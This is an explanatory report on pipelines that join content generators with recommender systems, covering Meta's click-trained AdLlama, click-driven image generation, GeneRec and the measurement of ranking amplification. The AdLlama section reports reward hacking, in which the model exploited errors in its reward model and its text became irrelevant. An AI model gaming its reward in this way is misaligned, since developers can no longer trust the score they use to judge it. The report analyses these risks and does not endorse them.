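# When machines both make content and choose who sees it: risks of automated pipelines from generation to attention

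## What it means to automate both making and choosing content

An automated content pipeline is a chain of computer systems that produces text, images, audio or video, decides which people see each item, and uses their responses to adjust what it does next. It relies mainly on two kinds of machine-learning system, whose behaviour comes from patterns in data rather than rules a programmer wrote. Generators produce the items; they include the language models behind chatbots and the models that make pictures or videos from written descriptions. Rankers, also called recommender systems, decide which items a person sees and in what order; they arrange the Facebook news feed and the YouTube homepage.

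Rankers have chosen what very large audiences see for many years. Generators good enough to fill a feed are much newer, and companies have only recently begun to join the two. Once they do, an item can reach an audience without anyone having judged it. How much this matters depends on what human judgment used to contribute.

### The four decisions of an editor

An editor makes four decisions: what to produce, whether to publish it, whom to show it to, and what to learn from the response. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, first published in 1950, studied how the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest made the second of these. For a week in February 1949 the editor, whom White calls Mr. Gates, kept every news-agency dispatch he decided not to print, and each night he wrote his reasons on the rejects. About 12,400 column inches of copy reached him that week, and he printed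 1,297, roughly a tenth. Many of his reasons were practical ("No space" appears 168 times). Others were matters of taste or politics, such as "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides", and White concluded that the selection of news was highly subjective.

Editors handled the fourth decision worse. White reports that when Walter Gieber studied the telegraph editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956, he found them passive, with no "real perception of their audience". The human baseline is therefore an editor who had prejudices and little feedback, but who had looked at the item, could usually give a reason for his choice, and would answer for it if a reader complained.

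Now take an advertisement for a small shop that sells walking boots. In a traditional campaign a copywriter produces it, the owner approves it, a media buyer chooses the audience, and somebody compares the sales figures afterwards. On the platforms of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, each step has an automated counterpart:

- *What to produce.* Marketers can generate different versions of one video, with other captions, clip lengths or end scenes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026).
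- *Whether to publish.* Meta often switches new AI features on for advertisers by default, as media buyers complained in Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), so the owner may never approve a particular version. Meta told the outlet that since March 2026 it has saved an advertiser's decision to opt out of its automated creative tools.
- *Whom to show it to.* Advertisers upload a varied set of advertisements for a broad audience, and Meta's systems work out which message suits which people.
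- *What to learn.* A creative platform that Meta announced in June 2026 is to learn from a business's earlier advertisements when it makes new ones, as the Greek trade report advertising.gr's *Meta* describes.

Meta supplies all four. Republic World's *Meta Unveils New AI-Powered Ad Tools to Turn Product Discovery Into Purchases* (2026) lists finding customers, personalising the advertisement and optimising on user behaviour as functions of the same tools. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) sums up the advertiser's remaining part as providing context and guidance. Mark Zuckerberg's stated goal is to go further, so that a business enters a card number and an objective and AI does the rest. The marketers who spoke to Marketing Brew thought this was a good way off.

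### Engagement, proxies and closed pipelines

Such a system can learn only from what it can record. Recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, is called engagement. Software cannot record whether a reader came away better informed or was later glad to have spent time on it. Developers therefore optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want.

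When a proxy goes wrong, platforms replace it with a measure that fixes its most visible fault but is still a proxy. Early rankers favoured items that people clicked on, and publishers responded with clickbait, headlines that earn a click for an article the reader closes at once. Platforms then turned to dwell time, the time a person stays on the page. Interconnects' *Recommendations are a game*, a newsletter essay from 2020, describes this history and adds that Facebook relied for a while on use of the share button.

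A pipeline is closed when no human judges individual items before viewers see them and audience response also trains or steers the generator. A weather site that publishes machine-written forecasts without anyone reading them first, but never looks at its traffic, is not closed because audience response doesn't affect the generator. A magazine whose editors use click figures to decide what to ask a language model for isn't closed either if they read every draft.

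### Sorting pipelines by the judgement that remains

Real arrangements differ in how many of the four decisions people still make about each item.

| Arrangement | What to produce | Whether to publish | Whom to show it to | What to learn from the response | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Reporters and editors | Editor | Editor, with one front page for all | Editor, on thin evidence | All four |
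| Human creator on a ranked feed | Creator | Creator, within platform rules | Ranker | Creator and ranker | Two, and part of a third |
| AI content farm | Operator picks themes, generator makes items | Operator, by the batch | Ranker | Operator follows the earnings, ranker follows engagement | Parts of three |
| Automated advertisement | Business sets the goal, generator makes versions | Business, or nobody | Ranker | The platform's systems | One at most, and the goal |
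| Video generated for one viewer | Generator, perhaps at the viewer's request | Nobody; at most an automatic filter | Settled in advance | The platform's systems | None, apart from any request |

The largest step down the table is an old one. Anyone who posts to a ranked feed already lets the ranker choose the audience. They also give up some control over what is learned from the response, because the ranker updates on it whether or not the creator looks at the figures. Content farms, businesses that use generators to produce items in bulk (often called "AI slop"), add automated production to that. Platforms contribute to this by paying for viral posts while building their own generation tools, as *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) describes. TikTok's rewards programme, for instance, pays mainly for virality, which as of August 2026 meant at least 100,000 views in the past 30 days.

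The farm and the advertisement can each be open or closed, depending on how they are run. A farm is open if its operator watches each video before uploading it, but closed if a script runs it and makes more of whatever earned the most the day before. For the boot shop, it depends on whether the owner approves each version of the advertisement and whether results influence the next batch.

In the last row, making and choosing become almost the same act. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) defines a recommender system in the usual way, as one that analyses explicit feedback (ratings) and implicit feedback (views, clicks) to suggest relevant items. It then describes a system that talks with a user to learn her preferences and either recommends a closely related existing item or generates a new one, such as a short personalised video. The paper reports that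 a research system named GeneRec can already make such videos and can rework existing content into other styles on instruction. When an item is generated for a single user, there is no separate step at which anyone could decide whether to publish it.

The table includes only judgements about single items. People still choose the objective, write the filters and decide what the system may not make. They now set rules instead of judging each item, and a rule applies to millions of items that its author will never see.

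### Where the idea comes from

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the underlying problem before any of these systems existed. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, a lecture published as a book chapter, Simon (1971) treated attention as the scarce resource. Information consumes attention as rabbits consume lettuce, he argued, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden of information therefore falls on the people who receive it. He gave the example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind during crises. The office bought faster printers, apparently without considering whether its officials could read any faster.

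Simon also proposed a test, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints. A new information-processing unit relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more than it gives out, or "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A ranker that takes in ten thousand posts and returns ten seems to pass, while a generator on its own fails because it adds more content. But Simon wanted a system that would reduce the time a manager must spend receiving information, and a ranker that optimises watch time is designed to increase the time users spend.

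His two discussants went further than he did in some respects. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, recounts how the political scientist Karl Deutsch described attention as a cycle in which a person notices something, tracks it, interprets it, chooses a response, acts, and learns from the result. In Deutsch's account the person paying attention does the learning, but in an engagement-driven pipeline the system also learns from the same episode, for a different purpose. The economist Martin Shubik worried about "virtually instantaneous feedback" in the hands of a television demagogue.

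In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon argued that the most popular rankers optimise numbers that are easy to measure and improve, such as clicks and time spent, but that correlate only weakly with what users care about. They define aligning a ranker as bringing it closer to users' values, so that it better reflects what people would want if they had more information and more time to deliberate, takes less effort to supervise, and is less likely to show traumatising or manipulative content.

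They also tried to estimate the size of the problem. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix together took about 2.4 billion hours of people's time a day, or 100 million person-years each year. If better-aligned rankers would make that time 1% better, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually to the present ones. The 1% is a guess, and Vendrov says in the essay that he has very low confidence in such numbers. In 2021 a caveat was added to the essay that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems was "quite weak and speculative". The argument about proxies still holds, since a ranker can serve people less well than it might without doing them demonstrable harm. The essay defines a recommender as software that helps users choose among a large number of items, but it does not discuss where the items come from.

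In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues drop that assumption. They start from the theory of cultural evolution, which holds that culture changes through variation (different ideas, practices and works exist), transmission (people pass them on) and selection (some become more common than others). They argue that machines now take part in all three. Image generators recombine concepts into new works, chatbots pass on knowledge much as a teacher does, and recommender systems select what people learn and from whom.

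In this vocabulary, a ranker adds no variation on its own, as Brinkmann and colleagues observe, but it affects variation indirectly because human creators anticipate what will be distributed most widely. In a closed pipeline, the results of selection go straight into the production of new variants, with no human creator in between who might choose not to follow them. The paper covers much more than feeds, and it presents its list of possible effects as tentative conjectures, including a future in which the selection of machine-made content is the main driver of cultural change.

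### The benefits claimed

People who build these systems have reasons beyond cost. Deldjoo and colleagues expect recommenders to help users cope with too much information and help sellers find buyers for less popular goods. They also expect generative models to improve recommendations for new items with few clicks. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that image generators let people without advanced artistic skills try out visual ideas, as digital cameras opened photography to people with limited technical knowledge. They don't assume that technology must keep widening access, since visual effects technology instead created new specialist professions and farming reduced the need to hunt.

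For small businesses, the argument for automation is that it gives them advertising they could not otherwise afford. The boot shop could never have paid an agency for twenty versions of its advertisement. Meta offered its AI business assistant first to small firms in the United States, and a second advertising.gr report on the company cites Meta's finding that businesses using the assistant cut their cost per advertising result by 12%. The figure comes from Meta, which sells the tool, and firms that adopt such a tool early may differ from those that do not.

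Practitioners' accounts are more mixed. Marketing Brew found an agency that places 60% to 70% of its Meta spending through the automated campaigns, mostly to choose audiences and set budgets, though its head of services complains of low-quality placements. Another marketer regularly tests Meta's tools for making advertisements and finds them consistently worse than those he uses elsewhere. A media director at a large agency had yet to meet a client willing to let the creative tools run freely. In this small sample, advertisers are fairly willing to automate the choice of audience but much less willing to automate the content of their advertisements.

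### Why joining the two systems adds risk

A ranker alone can choose only from content that already exists. If clicks are a poor proxy for value, it will promote items that get clicks without being valuable, but the supply of these is limited because someone had to think each one worth making. A generator with no audience data may write badly or falsely, but nothing pushes it towards whatever holds attention. In a closed pipeline, the generator uses audience data to make more of what the ranker wrongly promotes. If frightening captions sell more boots, the ranker shows them more often and the generator makes more of them. The shop's owner might have found these captions distasteful, but sees only that costs have fallen.

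The second risk does not require a bad incentive. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026), all of whom work at the image-sharing company Pinterest, argue that combining generation with recommendation causes some harms even without malice. In their model, a user has a hidden intent Θ and gives the system an input x, such as a search. The system returns y = λ(x), where λ may be one learned mapping or several in a row. The user's actual benefit is u = U(y | x, Θ). The designer cannot see Θ or u, so estimates both. The designer must also estimate personal attributes that the input does not reveal. For example, a search for "books for teenagers" reveals an age range but not gender.

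Suppose a first model guesses the gender anyway, and a second writes descriptions or picks covers to suit the guess. The second model cannot detect that its input was a guess, so the user sees a page that is consistent but wrong. Herlihy and colleagues add that harms of this kind can persist despite well-meant safeguards, or even arise from them. They also describe a harm they call sanitization, which may occur when people's inputs poorly match the designer's objectives or the generative model's built-in tendencies. Their paper offers a causal analysis with illustrations, so it shows how such harms could arise but does not measure how often they do.

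Errors can also accumulate. *EchoTrace* (2026), a study of recommenders that use language models, separates risks in generating content from risks in selecting it, and adds a third phase in which both kinds of output return to the training data. For example, a model might invent an occupation for a user, which would link that user to certain items without any basis in the original records. The next model would be trained on that link as if it were fact. The study presents this as a hypothesis to test.

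The obvious safeguard is to have people check the output, but this gets harder as the volume grows. Platforms fought clickbait by asking people to label examples and training a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, on the labels. Interconnects described in 2020 how human labelling becomes the bottleneck once content is generated faster than people can label it, and how the classifier starts to go out of date the day it is deployed.

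## How generators learn from audience response

Audience response can change what a generator produces without changing the generator. If the boot shop's advertisement with a muddy hillside gets more clicks than the one with a plain background, the shop's software can add "muddy hillside" to the prompt, the instructions it sends the generator. Or it can request thirty pictures, show them all for a day and keep the one with the most clicks. Developers who want a lasting change use the click records to adjust the generator's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The generator then makes more muddy hillsides for every shop that uses it, without being instructed to.

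The difference affects how easily someone can later find out why the advertisements look as they do. A person with access to a prompt can read it and see what changed, but nobody can find a preference for hillsides by reading billions of altered weights.

### Training on clicks: AdLlama

In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, all then at Meta, describe how the company trained a language model called AdLlama on clicks and tested it on Facebook. AdLlama powers Text Generation, a feature of Ads Manager, where advertisers build campaigns. Advertisers enter a text, and the model offers rewritten versions that they can use, edit or ignore. They can run up to five versions of an advertisement, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best.

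Meta launched the feature in November 2023 using the smallest version of Llama 2 Chat, its openly released chatbot model, trained to imitate examples of rewritten advertisements. A larger language model wrote the first set of examples, and contractors wrote some of the examples used to train an improved version. The rewrites followed instructions such as "paraphrase and shorten" or "pose as a question". This training did not take into account whether such rewrites earn clicks.

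AdLlama went through a further training stage, which Jiang and colleagues call reinforcement learning with performance feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces something, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. Chatbot developers often get the scores from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. Meta instead based the scores on whether Facebook users clicked.

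The researchers first had to isolate the effect of the wording, because an advertisement's click-through rate (CTR, clicks divided by times shown) also depends on its picture, its audience and what it sells. They used records from an older Meta feature that lets advertisers enter several texts of their own for one advertisement. These texts share the same picture, title and targeting, so the researchers attributed any difference in CTR to the words. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. This gave them about 7 million pairs, each labelled to show which text had the higher CTR.

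They then trained a reward model, which gives a score r to any text. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(text 1 beats text 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a 50% win probability, and a lead of 0.3 gives 57%. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probabilities to the wins that occurred, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser). The team also tried a model that predicted each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts, which the next step relies on.

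On pairs it had not seen in training, even the better reward model picked the text with the higher CTR only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Noise in the records probably explains part of this. At a CTR of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically moves that number by about 8 in either direction. Two texts whose true rates differ by a few per cent will therefore often be ranked in the wrong order. The records may also be biased. The older feature shifts delivery towards the better text while the advertisement runs, so the two texts may have reached different mixes of people. The reward model may therefore have learned from differences in clicks that were due to the audience rather than the wording.

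In the last step the generator writes new versions of existing advertisements, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the generator's weights in small steps. No Facebook user sees any of this text. For an original advertisement x and a generated version y, PPO tries to make the following as large as possible on average:

r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref) − α · length(y)

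- *Reward.* r(x, y) is the reward model's score, which stands in for clicks.
- *Drift penalty.* π is the generator in training and π_ref is a reference model, normally the generator as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to possible texts. It is zero when they agree and grows as the generator comes to favour texts that the reference would hardly ever produce. Without it, the generator could abandon ordinary advertising language for any odd phrasing that the reward model happened to overrate.
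- *Length penalty.* length(y) counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jiang and colleagues added this term because the generator otherwise tended to write texts that were too long.

The developers choose β and α, which set how heavily the two penalties count.

Despite the penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive after a certain number of PPO steps, even though PPO reliably raised the score. Jiang and colleagues think the generator had begun to exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. They couldn't use the original score to decide when to stop because it was still rising, so they chose which saved version of the generator to use with the help of a second reward model trained on different data and a small round of human comparisons.

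### What the Facebook test measured

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or the improved imitation model. Jiang and colleagues then compared the advertisers' CTRs in Facebook's mobile feed. They counted every new advertisement designed to prompt an action such as a purchase or a sign-up, whether or not the advertiser had used one of the model's suggestions.

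CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama than with the imitation model, a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The p-value was 0.0296, so if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% range from under 1% to about 13%. It is adjusted for each advertiser's past CTR and other characteristics. Without those adjustments, total clicks divided by total impressions gives a CTR of 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama, a gap of 13%, which is about twice the adjusted estimate.

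Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average against 16.8), but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that do well and had more to choose from. Some of the gain in CTR could come from this wider choice rather than from better wording, and the test can't separate the two. The test also doesn't show that AdLlama writes better than people do, since both groups had a model to help them.

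Jiang and colleagues measured clicks, impressions, and the numbers of advertisements and variations. They did not measure whether the texts were true or whether the people who clicked were better off. They acknowledge that CTR is a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a steady training signal. If a false claim that the boots are waterproof gets more clicks, the reward term gives it a higher score, and neither penalty applies to falsehood as such. The law firm BLB&G (2026) alleges in a complaint against Meta that scam advertisers also have access to Meta's creative tools. The allegation is unproven, but an objective based on clicks, drift and length would work equally well for scam advertisers.

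When Meta tested AdLlama, the pipeline was not closed, because an advertiser had to select each text before any user could see it. The model was also trained in a single round on past records, so it did not learn from the results of its own texts. Jiang and colleagues list both points as limitations. They suggest repeatedly feeding the results of generated advertisements back into training, which would let the model follow new trends and try formats that are missing from the old data. They also suggest weighting each text's CTR by the likelihood that an advertiser would select it. This would probably make the feature more useful, but it would also train the generator to win the advertiser's approval, which is the only human check on each text.

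### From text to pictures

Researchers were training ad text generators on clicks before AdLlama. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) credits Hughes and colleagues with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning for this in 2019, with a model's CTR predictions as the reward. Later researchers trained on pairs of texts from live tests, or treated two texts from the same group of advertisements as a "before" and an "after" if their CTRs differed by more than 10%. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) counts a generated text as successful if it beats the text written by the merchant or the platform in online testing.

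The same methods work for images. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), many of whom work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, apply them to product pictures in *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*. According to *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation*, researchers in recent work of this kind train a reward model on which images users prefer to click. They then use it to guide PPO, as Meta did, or to label the better image in each pair. The labelled pairs can be used for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the generator directly from them and needs no scoring during training.

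When a generator is rewarded for clicks, the risk of misleading buyers is greater with pictures than with text, because a product picture is meant to show what the buyer will receive. A generator that changes only the scenery still shows the boots on sale. But if it can also redraw the boots, the reward favours the boots that get the most clicks, even if they differ from those on sale.

*AdBooster* (2023) uses outpainting, which fills in the area around an existing image, to give each user a different picture. According to the paper, earlier systems could only match users with a fixed set of existing images. In *AdBooster*, a recommender uses data about a user to choose the best item, and a generator then uses the same data to make a picture of that item. Meta was preparing a coarser form of personalization for general use in October 2025, when Marketing Dive reported that the company's image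 tool would make several versions of an advertisement, each for a specific audience.

### Steering without retraining

A company can get much of the same effect without changing the model's weights. *Creative4U* (2025) describes a system that picks among advertising images on Taobao, one of the world's largest shopping platforms. A selector chooses images before the advertisement runs, and a ranker then refines the choice using live results. The researchers replaced only the selector and ran each test for a month. Compared with a bandit, which shifts views towards whichever option is doing well, their selector raised the click-through rate by 2.4% alone and by 1.32% when the live ranker followed it. The gain is probably smaller with the ranker because it corrects some of the bandit's mistakes.

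*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) combines selection with prompts. A language model receives the original text, the best-performing version so far and critiques based on past results, with instructions to write a revision that maximises a named engagement metric. A Bradley–Terry reward model scores the results offline. Live testing then uses Thompson sampling, which shows each candidate roughly in proportion to its current estimated probability of being the best.

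In a simulation with 30 candidates, this approach overtook the best human-written text once it had enough impressions. Dividing the impressions equally among the candidates left the result near the human baseline, so how the system tests its candidates matters a great deal. A generator whose weights never change can therefore still follow its audience closely, which is why the definition of a closed pipeline includes steering as well as training.

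Steering is in some ways easier to oversee than retraining. An operator can store every prompt and every rejected candidate, and the effect ends if she stops selecting for clicks, whereas a retrained generator keeps its changed behavior. The disadvantage of steering is that viewers have to see the losing candidates before the system can drop them.

### How much the advertiser still decides

According to Marketing Brew, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Meta had said it could fully automate advertising as soon as the end of 2026. Meta has since announced tools for most of the steps involved, although several were still in testing when announced.

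The most important announcement came on 23 June 2026 at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, where Meta presented an "end-to-end creative solution" that shows advertisers which advertisements are working, generates new ones from those results and tests them. Meta describes this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). Only selected advertisers got it at first. According to the trade site PPC Land (2026), marketers can refine its "brand memory", the part that learns from a business's earlier advertisements.

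Meta's description is consistent with prompts, selection or retraining, so it doesn't show whether one shop's clicks change the generator that other shops use. Meta still describes a role for people, calling the tool a shared space for creative and media teams that informs their next decisions. PPC Land reports that a workflow for approving changes was also in testing.

Much of the launch coverage repeated a figure cited by Meta. In a study of more than a million campaigns, each dollar of advertising brought in $4.13 of revenue on average, 25% more than in 2022. Hale presents this as a return that users of the new suite are already seeing. But the study ran in April and covered Meta's advertising in general, while the end-to-end tool was still being tested in June. The study used randomised experiments, which are a good method, but its result provides little evidence about whether automated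 creation helps.

Catalogue advertisements give the advertiser less to review. Meta's *Advantage+ Catalog Ads*, a developer page updated in May 2026, says the advertiser creates a feed with images, descriptions and prices, sets up tracking to measure purchases and define audiences, and creates and delivers advertisements from the catalogue. The page promotes this as a way to automate advertisements for thousands of items. In June, PPC Land reports, Meta announced that from the summer its sales campaigns would use each product's title, price, availability and description to assemble the best-performing advertisement for each viewer in real time.

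The boot shop's owner cannot approve such advertisements in advance, but she can still check that the prices in the feed are right and the descriptions honest. These checks cover much of what could go wrong as long as the system only arranges what she has supplied, but they cover less once it also writes or draws. Meta is moving in that direction. The Keyword (2026) lists automated creation of videos from catalogues among the products Meta announced in March.

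In June 2026, an Instagram advertisement for REI, an American outdoor retailer, showed a bicycle with two sets of handlebars. The OECD's *Meta AI Alters REI Bike Ad, Causing Consumer Backlash* (2026) records the incident. Viewers also noticed unreadable logos and a chain on the wrong side. According to REI's explanation, reported by PPC Land (2026), Meta had automatically enrolled the company in an AI personalisation tool, which altered a supplier's photograph. The picture circulated for about a week before REI removed it. The cycling site Singletracks quotes Meta's terms, in which advertisers acknowledge that they use these tools at their "sole discretion", but REI says it did not choose to use this one. Meta introduced saved opt-outs in March, but these help only advertisers who know that they need to opt out.

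Meta is giving its AI more control over advertisements while making advertisers responsible for the AI's edits. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*, reports that Meta's business assistant will be able to generate parts of an advertisement, update its targeting and change its budget. It will also take account of what the advertiser tried in the previous quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that new terms make advertisers solely responsible for the edits that Meta's AI makes. Advertisers can switch the tools off or try to review the output, but the volume makes review difficult. One agency told Marketing Brew that a client's request for 300 advertising assets grew to 1,000 once the agency had planned for four types of customer. Reviewing 1,000 assets at a minute each would take almost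 17 hours.

More than 8 million advertisers use Meta's generative tools, according to its chief marketing officer, Alex Schultz, cited by PPC Land. The tools also reach people who mainly make ordinary posts. Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI* (2026) describes an app for creators and businesses that advertise with Meta, which shows them what is working and helps them write more tailored messages.

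Rivals are building similar products. The Keyword found Meta and Google matching each other's features at the NewFronts, an annual set of presentations to advertisers, and PPC Land reports that nearly every large advertising platform brought AI products to Cannes. These announcements show what the companies sell, but they are poor evidence of how many advertisements run without anyone looking at them first.

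### Generating an item when retrieval fails

These tools all start with a seller, whereas *Generative Recommendation* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts with a viewer who can't find what she wants. She might want to see a particular singer perform a song in another style, but a ranking system can't show her that video if nobody has made it. Clicks are also a slow way for her to tell the system what she wants.

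Wang and colleagues propose GeneRec, which adds a generator to the recommender. A module called the instructor uses the user's requests and past behaviour to determine whether to generate anything. If so, an AI editor can adapt an existing item, for example by changing a video's style or cutting it into clips on different themes, or an AI creator can make a new item from scratch. The result can join the pool of human-made items and be ranked against them. It can also skip the ranking and go directly to the user if she has clearly asked for AI-generated content or has repeatedly rejected human-made items, for instance by marking them as disliked.

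Dislikes are ambiguous evidence for the second condition. Someone who rejects ten videos in a row may want a generated one instead, but she may also be tired of the subject or ready to close the app. GeneRec would use the same kind of evidence to assess whether generating a video was the right choice. Wang and colleagues propose measuring satisfaction through ratings, comments, click-through rate, dwell time and whether the user keeps coming back. A generator that learned from the last three would inherit the faults of the engagement proxies that rankers already use.

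To address the loss of an editor, Wang and colleagues want every generated item to pass "fidelity checks" for bias, privacy, safety, accuracy and legality, and to carry a digital watermark that identifies it as machine-made. The privacy check addresses a danger specific to this design, which is that an item built from one person's data may later reach others and reveal something about that person. Checking accuracy would be harder, because the facts in each item must be compared with reliable sources, and there is very little time for that when a video is made on request for one viewer.

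They also consider deleting items once the user has seen them, so that nobody can reuse them in the wrong context. That would protect her privacy but also remove the evidence if she wanted to complain.

GeneRec was a proposal when it was published. In tests of its editor and creator on short videos, the methods of the time could do some of the tasks.

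## How ranking systems choose and amplify content

Once a generated video joins a platform's pool, as GeneRec would allow, it competes with everything people have uploaded. The ranker predicts how each viewer will respond to each item, and it can do this without information about who or what made the item.

### From millions of items to one screen

Platforms hold far more items than a large model could score every time someone opens an app, so they choose in stages. A fast, rough retrieval model cuts the pool to a shortlist, and a slower, more accurate ranking model orders it. Meta, for example, has tens of millions of advertisements it could show whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, the trade publication AdExchanger reported in October 2026. Meta's retrieval system, Andromeda, narrows these to a shortlist that the person might like, and a larger model picks which one to show. An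 advertisement that Andromeda leaves out won't be shown, however highly the larger model would have scored it.

The ranking model usually predicts several responses at once. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). Among them were retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. The ranker then needs a single number for each item, and the usual way to get one is a weighted sum:

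score(u, i) = w₁ · p₁(u, i) + w₂ · p₂(u, i) + … + w_K · p_K(u, i)

Here p₁(u, i) is the predicted probability that user u gives the first kind of response to item i, w₁ is the weight on that response, and K is the number of kinds of response. The feed shows the items with the highest scores first.

Suppose the shortlist for a keen walker's feed has three posts. The table gives invented predictions for three responses to each post, and the post's score under two sets of weights. The first set favours conversation, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and 2 for a two-minute stay. The second favours likes, with weights of 5, 1 and 2 for the same responses.

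| Post | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score with weights 1, 10, 2 | Score with weights 5, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photograph from a hilltop | 20% | 2% | 2% | 0.44 (last) | 1.06 (top) |
| An angry post about a landowner who closed a footpath | 5% | 10% | 6% | 1.17 (top) | 0.47 (last) |
| A guide to waterproofing old boots | 8% | 1% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.81 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but the posts rank in the opposite order. A platform might choose the first set simply because replies bring people back to the app, and the angry post would rise to the top even though no one decided to promote anger.

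The probabilities come from data on past behaviour, but people choose the weights, or at least the test used to set them. Milli and colleagues note that platforms compare versions of a ranker on random groups of users to find the one that retains users best. Most of the human judgement left in such a ranker is therefore in a few weights that apply to every post. The formula has no term for whether a post is true or whether a person made it. A ranker may still score machine-made items higher than similar human-made ones, called source bias, but only because its predictions differ for the two.

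### Items without a history

A ranker that learns from past responses has little to go on when an item is new, which is called the cold-start problem. According to AdExchanger, Meta's models used to tie performance to labels for each advertiser, campaign, product and piece of creative work. They might learn that one picture did well with people who engage with posts about a certain hobby. A new picture had a new label, so Meta had to show it to people to find out how it performed.

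This put a practical limit on mass production. If the boot shop's software made 1,000 versions of an advertisement and each needed 2,000 views, the minimum in the records Meta used to train AdLlama, a full test would take two million views, more than a small shop can afford.

Meta's new recommendation model, GenRecs, reduces the need for such tests. Language models read each advertisement's text and images and describe it with "semantic tokens", a shared vocabulary for attributes such as brand, colour, fit and style, so the ranker can treat a new brown leather boot as similar to the boots a person has bought before. Matt Steiner, a Meta vice president, told AdExchanger that this shortens the learning phase but does not remove it.

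GenRecs also powers a second retrieval model, which works like a small language model. It uses the posts and advertisements a person engages with to predict which other advertisements will be relevant. Meta adds this model's suggestions to those of the original retrieval model. Meta uses another system, GEM, to train the smaller models that rank advertisements in each part of its apps, but GEM does not pick advertisements itself. The latest version of GEM uses a history twice as long for each user.

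Meta says improvements in its ranking increased clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions (purchases and similar actions) by 15.7% in the second quarter of 2026. The quarter ended three months before the announcement, so it is unclear how much of these increases came from GenRecs.

Platforms are also applying language models to ordinary posts. On an earnings call in July 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that a language model had scanned every public Instagram post for topic and tone, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Says It Has Scanned Every Single Public Instagram Post*. He said that more personalised recommendations, including more fresh content, had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. He also described reshares and time spent as strong indicators that Instagram was matching content to users better. X has adopted a ranker based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's xAI.

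A ranking system that analyses content should help people who generate it in bulk, because a new item's predicted score depends partly on what it resembles. A generator that imitates last week's successes can benefit from their record before anyone has seen the imitation. Resemblance may also be misleading, since two boot advertisements could get the same tokens for brand, colour and style when only one of the shops has the boots in stock.

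### Measuring amplification

Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from ranking, compared with a stated baseline. Twitter had an unusually good baseline because, when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the old feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the remaining users, who had the ranked feed. Twitter employed several of the researchers.

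They measured the amplification of a set of tweets T as:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw a tweet in T ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

If 6% of people with the ranked feed and 4% of those with the chronological feed saw a tweet from a given party, amplification is 50%. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

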